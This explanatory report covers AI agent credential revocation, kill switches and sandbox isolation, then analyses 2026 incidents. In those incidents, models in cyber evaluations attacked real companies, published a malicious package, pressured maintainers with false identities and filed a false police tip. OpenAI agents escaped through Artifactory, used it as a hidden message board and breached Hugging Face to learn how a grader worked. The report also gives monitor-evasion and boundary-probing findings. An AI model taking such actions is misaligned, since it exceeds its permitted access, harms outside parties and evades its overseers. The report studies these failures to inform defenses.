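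In March, Okta promised in its marketing that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent misbehaved, which went further than its support article. In a datasheet, Okta claims only that deactivation prevents new token requests and future authorizations, which is consistent with the support article. A customer who relied on the March promise could have underestimated the time needed to revoke access by as much as the full lifetime of a token.

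This has partly changed since June. In July, Okta (2026) announced Agent Gateway, a proxy between agents and the tools they call, initially as a research release. SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reports that at its September conference, the company described a planned kill switch that would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an agent is deactivated. On December 2, Okta released a "Runtime Kill Switch" for agents linked to a gateway. According to the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), once an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway stops accepting its requests, "usually within seconds". Okta's help page confirms that this also blocks access tokens that haven't expired.

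So the gap has closed for agents that work through the gateway, at least in Okta's preview environments, which often get features before production does. An administrator still has to trigger the switch. A 2026 blog post from Okta lists automatic triggering from risk signals as "coming soon", and the December announcement mentions only manual deactivation. The switch also works only at the gateway. If acme's agent connects to GitHub directly with a token from GitHub, deactivating the agent in Okta won't make GitHub refuse that token.

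Since November, the gateway has also logged an event when it refuses an agent that someone deactivated after Okta issued its token. Okta suggests using this event to confirm that a shutdown worked. But the event appears only if the agent tries again with an unexpired token, so an empty log may just mean that the agent has stopped making requests. To prove that the shutdown worked, acme would have to send a test request with the old token.

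### The exposure window, worked through

The exposure window is the sum of the time to detect misuse, the time to decide on a response and the time-to-revoke. Suppose acme takes 10 minutes to detect that its agent is misusing a token, 15 minutes to decide to shut the agent down and 2 minutes to disable its account. The agent may have renewed a 60-minute token just before the account was disabled. If nobody revokes that token, it works for another hour, so the time-to-revoke is 62 minutes and the exposure window is 87. If acme also revokes the agent's tokens and the revocation reaches every service within a minute, the time-to-revoke falls to 3 minutes and the exposure window to 28.

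The intrusion at Hugging Face suggests how much an agent can do in that time. It involved about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, an average of 4.9 a minute.

| Arrangement | Detection (min) | Decision (min) | Time-to-revoke (min) | Exposure window (min) | Actions at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, left to expire | 10 | 15 | 62 | 87 | 425 |
| 5-minute tokens, left to expire | 10 | 15 | 7 | 32 | 156 |
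| Tokens revoked, with 1 minute to spread | 10 | 15 | 3 | 28 | 137 |
| Tokens revoked, with no wait for a decision | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 64 |

The first two rows are worst cases. If the agent renews its token at a random time, a 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average and the window is 57 minutes. It still makes sense to plan for the worst case, because anyone who can renew the token can always have a fresh one. The action counts are rougher because an agent might work in bursts. They also don't measure damage, since a single action can delete a repository.

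Once revocation spreads within a minute, acme would gain far more by letting the engineer on duty deactivate an agent without asking anyone than by making revocation spread faster. Okta encourages this, telling customers that a misconfiguration or an out-of-scope action is reason enough, even without a confirmed compromise. An administrator can reactivate the agent later, so a false alarm only interrupts some work.

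Automatic triggers could remove the decision altogether, but attackers could exploit them. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification for managing agents' identities, warns that an attacker who can activate the kill switch can shut down legitimate agents. It therefore limits who may use the switch and suggests asking a senior person to confirm. In acme's case, even a five-minute wait for confirmation would be longer than the whole time-to-revoke.

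### What a stated revocation time has to specify

A company that promises to revoke an agent's access "within a minute" might count that minute from when the monitoring system raises an alarm, when somebody gives the order to revoke access, or when the identity provider processes that order. At Acme, the order comes 15 minutes after the alarm.

The end point of the measurement is even easier to get wrong. Babu describes compliance reports that show a pass once the identity system has sent its deactivation requests, whether or not the services act on them. AEGIS sets a stricter end point, which is when no enforcement point in the operator's deployment accepts the credential. The operator must publish the maximum time from the revocation command to that point and provide a way to verify it. For a kill switch, the limit is 60 seconds.

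Another clause in the same draft forbids using a revoked credential for any action that hasn't completed "at the moment of revocation". This is hard to reconcile with allowing 60 seconds for the command to spread, unless the moment of revocation means the end of that minute. An auditor could test the 60-second limit more easily than this clause.

The promise also has to specify which systems it covers. Okta's "within seconds" applies to its gateway. AEGIS covers the operator's own deployment and leaves revocation across organisations to a later version, although an agent may be able to do the most damage in outside services such as GitHub. AEGIS also requires revocation to remove any access the agent delegated to other agents, including access they passed on, while leaving alone any permissions those agents hold independently.

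The time-to-revoke for a single shutdown is the time the slowest service takes to stop accepting the agent's token. Suppose acme's agent has tokens at five services, which stop accepting them 5 seconds, 8 seconds, 10 seconds, 30 seconds and 40 minutes after the order to revoke. The median is 10 seconds, but the agent still has access somewhere for 40 minutes. A median only makes sense across repeated shutdowns, and "usually within seconds" leaves out how long the unusual cases take.

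Slow cases become more likely as the number of services grows. If each of 20 services independently has a 95% chance of finishing within a minute, the chance that they all do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A usable promise from acme might read: "Within a maximum of 60 seconds after an administrator deactivates the agent, GitHub, the issue tracker, the package mirror and the model's API will reject every credential held by the agent or by any agent it delegated to." acme could check this promise in drills.

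### When a thief has the signing key

Revoking tokens one by one works only if acme knows which tokens exist. A thief with the identity provider's signing key can make new ones for any agent or user, with any permissions.

A standard revocation request has to include the token, so acme can't use one to revoke the forged tokens, which neither it nor its identity provider has seen. Revoking every token on record doesn't affect the forged ones, and if acme finds and blocks one, the thief can make another. Disabling the agent's account doesn't help at services that don't check its status with the identity provider. Short token lifetimes don't help much either, because the thief chooses the expiry time.

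acme has to replace the key and get every service to stop trusting the old one. Services typically download the issuer's public keys from a published list and keep a copy. Once the identity provider removes the old key from that list, each service starts refusing the forged tokens when it next updates its copy, so the time-to-revoke depends on the slowest update. Legitimate tokens signed with the old key fail as well, and every agent and employee has to get new ones.

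Introspection offers some protection against forged tokens if the issuer looks up each token in its own records. The issuer will find no record of a forged token and can report it as inactive. If the issuer only verifies the signature, it will accept the forged token.

### Reducing the need to revoke

Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as an alternative to immediate revocation. At acme, cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 shortens the exposure window from 87 minutes to 32, almost as much as revocation does, without changes to the services. But the agent has to renew its tokens twelve times as often, and an outage at the identity provider stops the agent within five minutes.

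Short lifetimes also do little if a thief can renew the token. An agent with five-minute access tokens and a 90-day refresh token still holds a 90-day credential. One solution is to give the agent a temporary identity issued by the platform it runs on, so there is no long-lived secret to steal. Okta (2026) added this for agents in November, using the SPIFFE standard. The agent identifies itself with a short-lived token from the customer's identity system for software, so nobody has to create, store or rotate a separate secret. A shutdown also has to cover that identity system, because otherwise the agent can keep getting new identities.

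Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) explains why this approach isn't more common. An agent can exchange such an identity for a very short-lived access token, but many services don't support the exchange, so the operator has to build one.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and rents out sandboxes, prefers credential injection through a proxy on the same machine as the sandbox. In one of its examples, the proxy looks up a different secret for each sandbox.

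Injection keeps the secret from the agent and also makes a shutdown simpler. acme can delete the secret stored for that sandbox, or the rule that adds it, without waiting for GitHub or anyone else to act. The time-to-revoke is then the time the proxy takes to apply the change and finish or cut off requests already under way. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* makes a similar argument for its gateway, contrasting a single cut-off point with rotating keys across every connected application. Okta is a vendor, but the advantage is real when many agents share a key.

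The secrets are still in the proxy, and some may be long-lived. If someone breaks into the proxy, acme has to rotate them all, possibly at each service separately.

A misbehaving agent can also use an injected credential to create a new one. For example, if the proxy adds a GitHub token with broad permissions to the agent's requests, the agent could ask GitHub for a new access key and receive it in the reply. That key would work from any computer and might keep working after acme removed the rule from the proxy. acme should give the injected token no permission to create credentials, and after any shutdown it should check each service for keys the agent added.

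## Incident reports: sandboxes that were connected to the internet

In most of the incidents that came to light in the summer and autumn of 2026, AI models were working in environments with an open internet connection, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Some operators had meant to close the network but hadn't, and others had left it open on purpose. In the OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face, the models did have to get past a barrier. That incident prompted the searches that uncovered many of the other cases.

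### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic began searching for test runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a sandbox that should have been sealed off. The search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in exercises from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several AI labs.

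In these exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to find a piece of secret text called the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure how well an unreleased model can attack computers, so it runs them without the filters that normally block such work. Claude could reach the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

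Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The fictional target in its exercise had almost the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model got stuck, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public package registry. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Claude used these to enter the company's live database.

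An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one real company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

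The location of the open connection varied between exercises. In the Opus 4.7 exercise, the model's own container was online. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet through the machines they were meant to attack, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. A default-deny rule on the model's container alone might have stopped only Opus 4.7. Because a model is supposed to take control of its target, Irregular needed to block outbound traffic from every machine in the exercise, including the targets.

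### Months without an alarm

Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody noticed at the time. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a group of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the January incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this process found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

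By July 30, Anthropic had contacted two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Because detection was so slow, even revoking the credentials instantly would barely have shortened the exposure window.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its investigation, identified the three incidents on the second and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27.

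Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the company hadn't configured its isolation controls for these tests and that it corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. But at least one of the open routes had been there since January. Trying to reach a public website from every machine before each run would probably have revealed it. Anthropic agrees that careful checks of every path to the internet would have helped.

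Anthropic has made mistakes similar to Irregular's. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, and that models had used them. None of these led to an outside system being compromised.

### The same evaluator at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar problem. OpenAI's models had reached the internet during capture-the-flag exercises, again despite a prompt stating that they couldn't. According to an OpenAI post quoted in Willison (2026), the fictional target in one test shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited the real website.

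Meta confirmed its own case on August 5. CTV News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service. Gold identifies the model as Muse Spark in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

Google's case dates from May. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Gemini entered the systems of three companies. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model thought the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it apparently didn't retrieve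 any information.

Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July, but the public learned of Gemini's involvement only in September, from the *Wall Street Journal*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. That explanation is generous to Google, since the model stopped only after it had broken into real companies.

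In all of these cases, the internet access was a mistake. Irregular itself says in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the access was unintentional.

### An open network by choice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but Willison was surprised that nothing restricted what they could reach on the internet.

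AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of those tests took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single test. Much of this activity came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent used false identities to pressure the project's maintainers, and a person at the project refused the code.

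On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

That hour is much better than anything in the Irregular cases, but it is counted from the alert, and the activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring caught the agent because of an unusual kind of traffic. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

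AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects. For instance, an outsider who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

### A form on a police website

Anthropic's October 9 report covered Claude's actions on ordinary websites. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude filled in the form and suggested it might have information about the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

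Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything that could have destructive consequences. They didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Claude left the fields for a name and contact details blank. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and stopped the automated process that had produced it. The police heard about it on October 7 and called the delay unacceptable.

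In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of the behavior in the October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

### The cases compared

In the table, "closed" means that the operator intended to block internet access.

| Case | Intended network | Actual network | Who detected it | Delay before detection | Known harm |
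|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months | Entered a third party's system and read one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Anthropic's July review | Up to about 3 months | Took credentials and live data, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Anthropic's July review | Up to about 3 months | Malicious package on 15 systems, entered one company's database |
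| Anthropic's internal research model, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Anthropic's July review | Up to about 3 months | Entered one company's systems |
| OpenAI models, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Irregular, which notified OpenAI | Not published | Exploited a real website |
| Meta's Muse Spark, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Irregular, which notified the labs | Not published | Exploited a third-party service |
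| Google's Gemini, at Irregular | Closed | Open | Irregular, which notified the labs | About 2 months | Entered three companies' systems; Google reports no harm |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at AISI | Open | Open | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days | Limited effects; AISI found no resulting harm |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, web tasks | Open | Open | Anthropic | 72 days | False police tip, marked as spam |

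Internet access was given by mistake in the seven Irregular cases and intentionally in the other two. None of the models had to break out of a sandbox to get it. Mythos 5 at Irregular came closest to obtaining access itself, because it used credentials it found. However, collecting credentials is a normal part of such an exercise, and Anthropic classes the route as an open path.

### Whether default-deny would have prevented them

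Denying outbound network access by default would have prevented the Irregular cases, provided the rule covered every machine in the exercise. Anthropic also believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Semafor reports that Irregular has now cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, so the exercises apparently didn't need it.

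But Irregular and the labs had already intended to block internet access by default. They relied on a restriction that nobody had tested, and then told the models it was in force.

At AISI, denying outbound access by default would have stopped much of the activity, but how much depends on the allowlist. The agents needed to download tools, and a list of download sites would have excluded Tor and the file-transfer service an agent used to contact people. GitHub is harder to restrict because it is a common source of tools, but the attempt to insert malicious code also took place there. A rule allowing only GET requests to GitHub would have let the agents download public code while blocking attempts to create accounts or propose changes. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

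The Haiku case is the worst fit for an allowlist, because nobody can list randomly selected pages in advance. Anthropic could still have restricted which HTTP methods Claude could use. Logging in, creating an account, making a purchase and submitting a form all normally require a POST request, so a proxy that refused POST would have enforced several of Claude's written instructions and closed the gap they left. But many legitimate web tasks also use POST. If Anthropic wanted to see Claude complete such tasks, it needed copies of the sites or a person to approve each submission.

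### The network and the models

Many people have an open internet connection and don't break into companies, so one could argue that the models were at fault and that better network rules would only hide the problem.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend). Claude had been prompted to attack a target and told that it had no internet access, so it could arguably assume that everything it reached was part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised a real company.

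Anthropic revised this account in September after a closer analysis, and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

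Anthropic also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still continued in roughly 45% of replays, about the same rate as without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

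Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice denying access, and in none when the operator prohibited it. The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring given that it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic gave the model an approved way to abandon an impossible task, it used that option every time it found its target gone.

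These experiments are limited because an edited transcript can't fully reproduce the original environment, other AI models graded most of the results, and a model partway through an attack may continue partly because it has already started. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the models simply made a reasonable mistake about where they were.

The two explanations are compatible because the harm required both an open network and a model that would use it in this way. If Irregular had closed the network, Mythos 5 would have reasoned just as badly, but its package wouldn't have reached PyPI. Even with the network open, nobody would have been harmed if the model had stopped at the first sign of a real company. Anthropic describes the configuration error as the proximate cause and says it exposed a second failure in the models.

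Operators have reason to fix the network first, because they can test a network rule before a run and the rule applies to every model. Training has reduced severely harmful actions but has not eliminated them. In a simulated version of these exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the simulation software was designed to provoke bad behavior.

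A firewall rule would also block a connection regardless of how the model explains its actions. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

The objection is stronger when the task requires the internet. In both the AISI case and the Haiku test, the model had been given access, which left much more to its judgment.

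### What the reported cases leave out

Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. The total includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic hasn't published how many actually had an open connection, so 0.004% isn't the chance that a model with open access will attack someone. The search also missed the January incident.

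AISI's figures are more informative because all 122 runs had internet access. Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

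Anthropic and AISI published detailed reports, while Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper had found it. Security experts criticised Irregular's own review, partly because it didn't give the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The incidents that four labs reported at Irregular all stem from that company's failure to isolate its exercises, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are elsewhere. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI plans one too.

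None of these cases compares the same models on the same exercises with the network closed. A model that finds the network closed may look for a way around the block, and the incidents at Irregular and AISI can't show how often that happens. Anthropic has tested this in simulation, using coding tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

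## Incident report: the OpenAI sandbox that had no direct internet access

OpenAI's sandbox had the kind of rule that Irregular's exercises lacked. In July 2026, the models working in it had no direct internet connection and could reach little beyond an internal service for installing software. They got out through that service and broke into Hugging Face.

Most of the evidence about the network comes from OpenAI, whose technical report of August 26 includes a dated log of events. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account. The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness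 of its safeguards, so no independent investigator has publicly assessed the network controls. Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack on its own systems.

### The intended design

OpenAI ran each training or testing job in its own container, where the agent could use tools such as a command line and Python. Separate controls for each job determined what the container could reach. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access. Others could install packages from internal mirrors, mainly Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Some jobs could also read web pages through a cache with centrally enforced rules. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment for its cybersecurity tests "highly isolated".

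This is a default-deny design with a very short allowlist, much like the version of acme's sandbox that gets its packages from an internal mirror. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access only for downloading and installing packages. Agents later used it to reach unrelated websites, so any rules on its own outbound traffic evidently didn't restrict it to package registries.

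Many jobs also shared one Artifactory installation and one login. OpenAI had isolated the containers from each other, but they could all access that installation, and agents could save files there.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. It hasn't published what the tests covered, or whether anyone tried to reach the internet through Artifactory.

### From a blocked spreadsheet to the open internet

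On May 8, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive files, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, but saved a file there while trying. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart came to use Artifactory as a message board.

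On May 26, agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, partly thanks to information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board in early July.

The web cache's rules allowed agents to do more than read. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated job used the cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed their requests to other sites. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack.

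By the end of June 26, agents had administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

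Heavy agent activity continued for another week and crashed Artifactory on July 4. Responders discovered only then that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

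The repair held for less than two days. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and by 00:06 on July 8 agents had used it to reach a public website.

On July 9, an agent gained administrator rights over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

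The agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. JFrog has since released fixes. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, says the release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Once online, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On July 10, they found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. Early on Saturday, July 11, they used these credentials and more unknown flaws to read secrets from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, they ran their own commands on one of the servers.

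In under 13 hours, the agents went from that single worker to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test.

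Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 3,779 of them date from July 9, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and 7,677 from July 11. The recovered actions averaged 2.7 a minute over the whole period and 5.3 on July 11, so the 4.9 a minute in acme's exposure windows is closer to the pace of the busiest day than to the average.

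Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, 2026) and shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, was about unusual activity in its own systems. OpenAI connected the two cases a day later, almost eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through Artifactory.

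### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the ExploitGym team, that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's grader checked only whether an agent had found the right piece of text, so an agent could pass by using another method.

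The agents didn't know this. Within hours of setting up a new message board on July 8, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check their method.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI, in its first statement, and Hugging Face, in its reconstruction, had both concluded that the agents wanted the solutions. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the motives overlapped. These counts come from an AI model's reading of the transcripts, which the researchers didn't have time to check carefully.

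Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment to finish a task when a tool was missing or broken. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that model's training to June 11, when the route through Artifactory was already open, so the model may have learned to look there during training. If so, rebuilding Artifactory, which erased the agents' messages, did not remove what the model had learned from using it.

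OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the instructions and safeguards of its public products. In tests after the incident, which OpenAI calls preliminary, a production setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even that reduction might not have been enough, because the July runs involved tens of thousands of agents and a single agent can find a way out that the rest can use.

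### What held and what failed

OpenAI's report describes an agent that tried to connect directly on July 9 and failed, and it doesn't describe any agent that succeeded. OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that the Modal application was useful to the agents when direct access to Hugging Face was blocked. The July 9 block worked even though the agent had taken over its own virtual machine, which suggests that OpenAI enforced the block somewhere the agent couldn't change it.

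We can still only infer that the direct block held throughout, because OpenAI hasn't published its firewall logs or the number of direct attempts. OpenAI's July 21 statement also described the escape differently from the August report, in which Artifactory itself is the main way out. The statement said that after exploiting Artifactory, the models moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

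The block would probably have failed eventually. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster that supported the sandboxes. They used that access to create load balancers, which take in traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed part of the sandbox system to the internet. An agent with that much control over the network may be able to change a rule that previously blocked it.

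The weak point was the allowlist. OpenAI let agents contact Artifactory and let Artifactory contact the internet, which gave the agents an indirect path to the internet. After the July crash, OpenAI fixed the flaw but left Artifactory online, and the agents soon found other flaws. This is the best evidence from this incident for cutting a permitted service's own connections instead of relying on patches.

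### Which single change would have broken the chain

Nobody has rerun the tests with a different setup, so the effects in this table are inferences from the order of events.

| Change | Route to the internet | Message board in Artifactory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No package service | Closed | Gone | Operators install every package beforehand |
| Package service without internet access | Closed | Still possible | Operators need another way to add new packages |
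| Separate package service for each run | Probably open | Gone | Thousands of copies to run |
| Stopping the run on June 27 | Closed only if OpenAI also found the route | Closed only if OpenAI also removed it | Delayed tests |

**Removing Artifactory would have closed the route most reliably.** OpenAI removed it after the incident. OpenAI says some jobs needed to install packages, but doesn't say whether ExploitGym was one of them. If it wasn't, OpenAI took the risk unnecessarily.

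OpenAI could have cut off Artifactory's own internet access and still let agents install packages by stocking it from a separate system that the agents couldn't reach. The agents might still have taken control of Artifactory, but they couldn't have used it to contact Hugging Face. This looks like the most worthwhile of the four changes because it works even if nobody knows about the flaws.

A weaker version would have let Artifactory contact only the sources it needed. That might not have been enough, because those sources apparently included GitHub and external container registries, where strangers can publish files. The agents stored data and attack tools in an account on one such platform.

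Giving each run its own copy of Artifactory would have prevented agents from sharing their discoveries there. Wijk and colleagues believe that agents using the board achieved things no single agent of similar ability was likely to manage. But in July, agents reached the internet about 16 hours before the first recorded message on the rebuilt service, so they apparently didn't need the board for that. One agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files from its servers, though it seems to have started searching because another agent asked it to. Separate copies would probably have made the attack much smaller, but it could still have happened.

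Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended it two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. But a pause only helps if somebody uses it to find and close the agents' route to the internet. OpenAI paused its tests after the July crash, and agents were back online within about a day of the restart. The June responders already knew that agents were moving through the network by way of Artifactory, so they might well have found the internet access too if they had investigated further.

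### A badly built sandbox, or models too capable for one barrier

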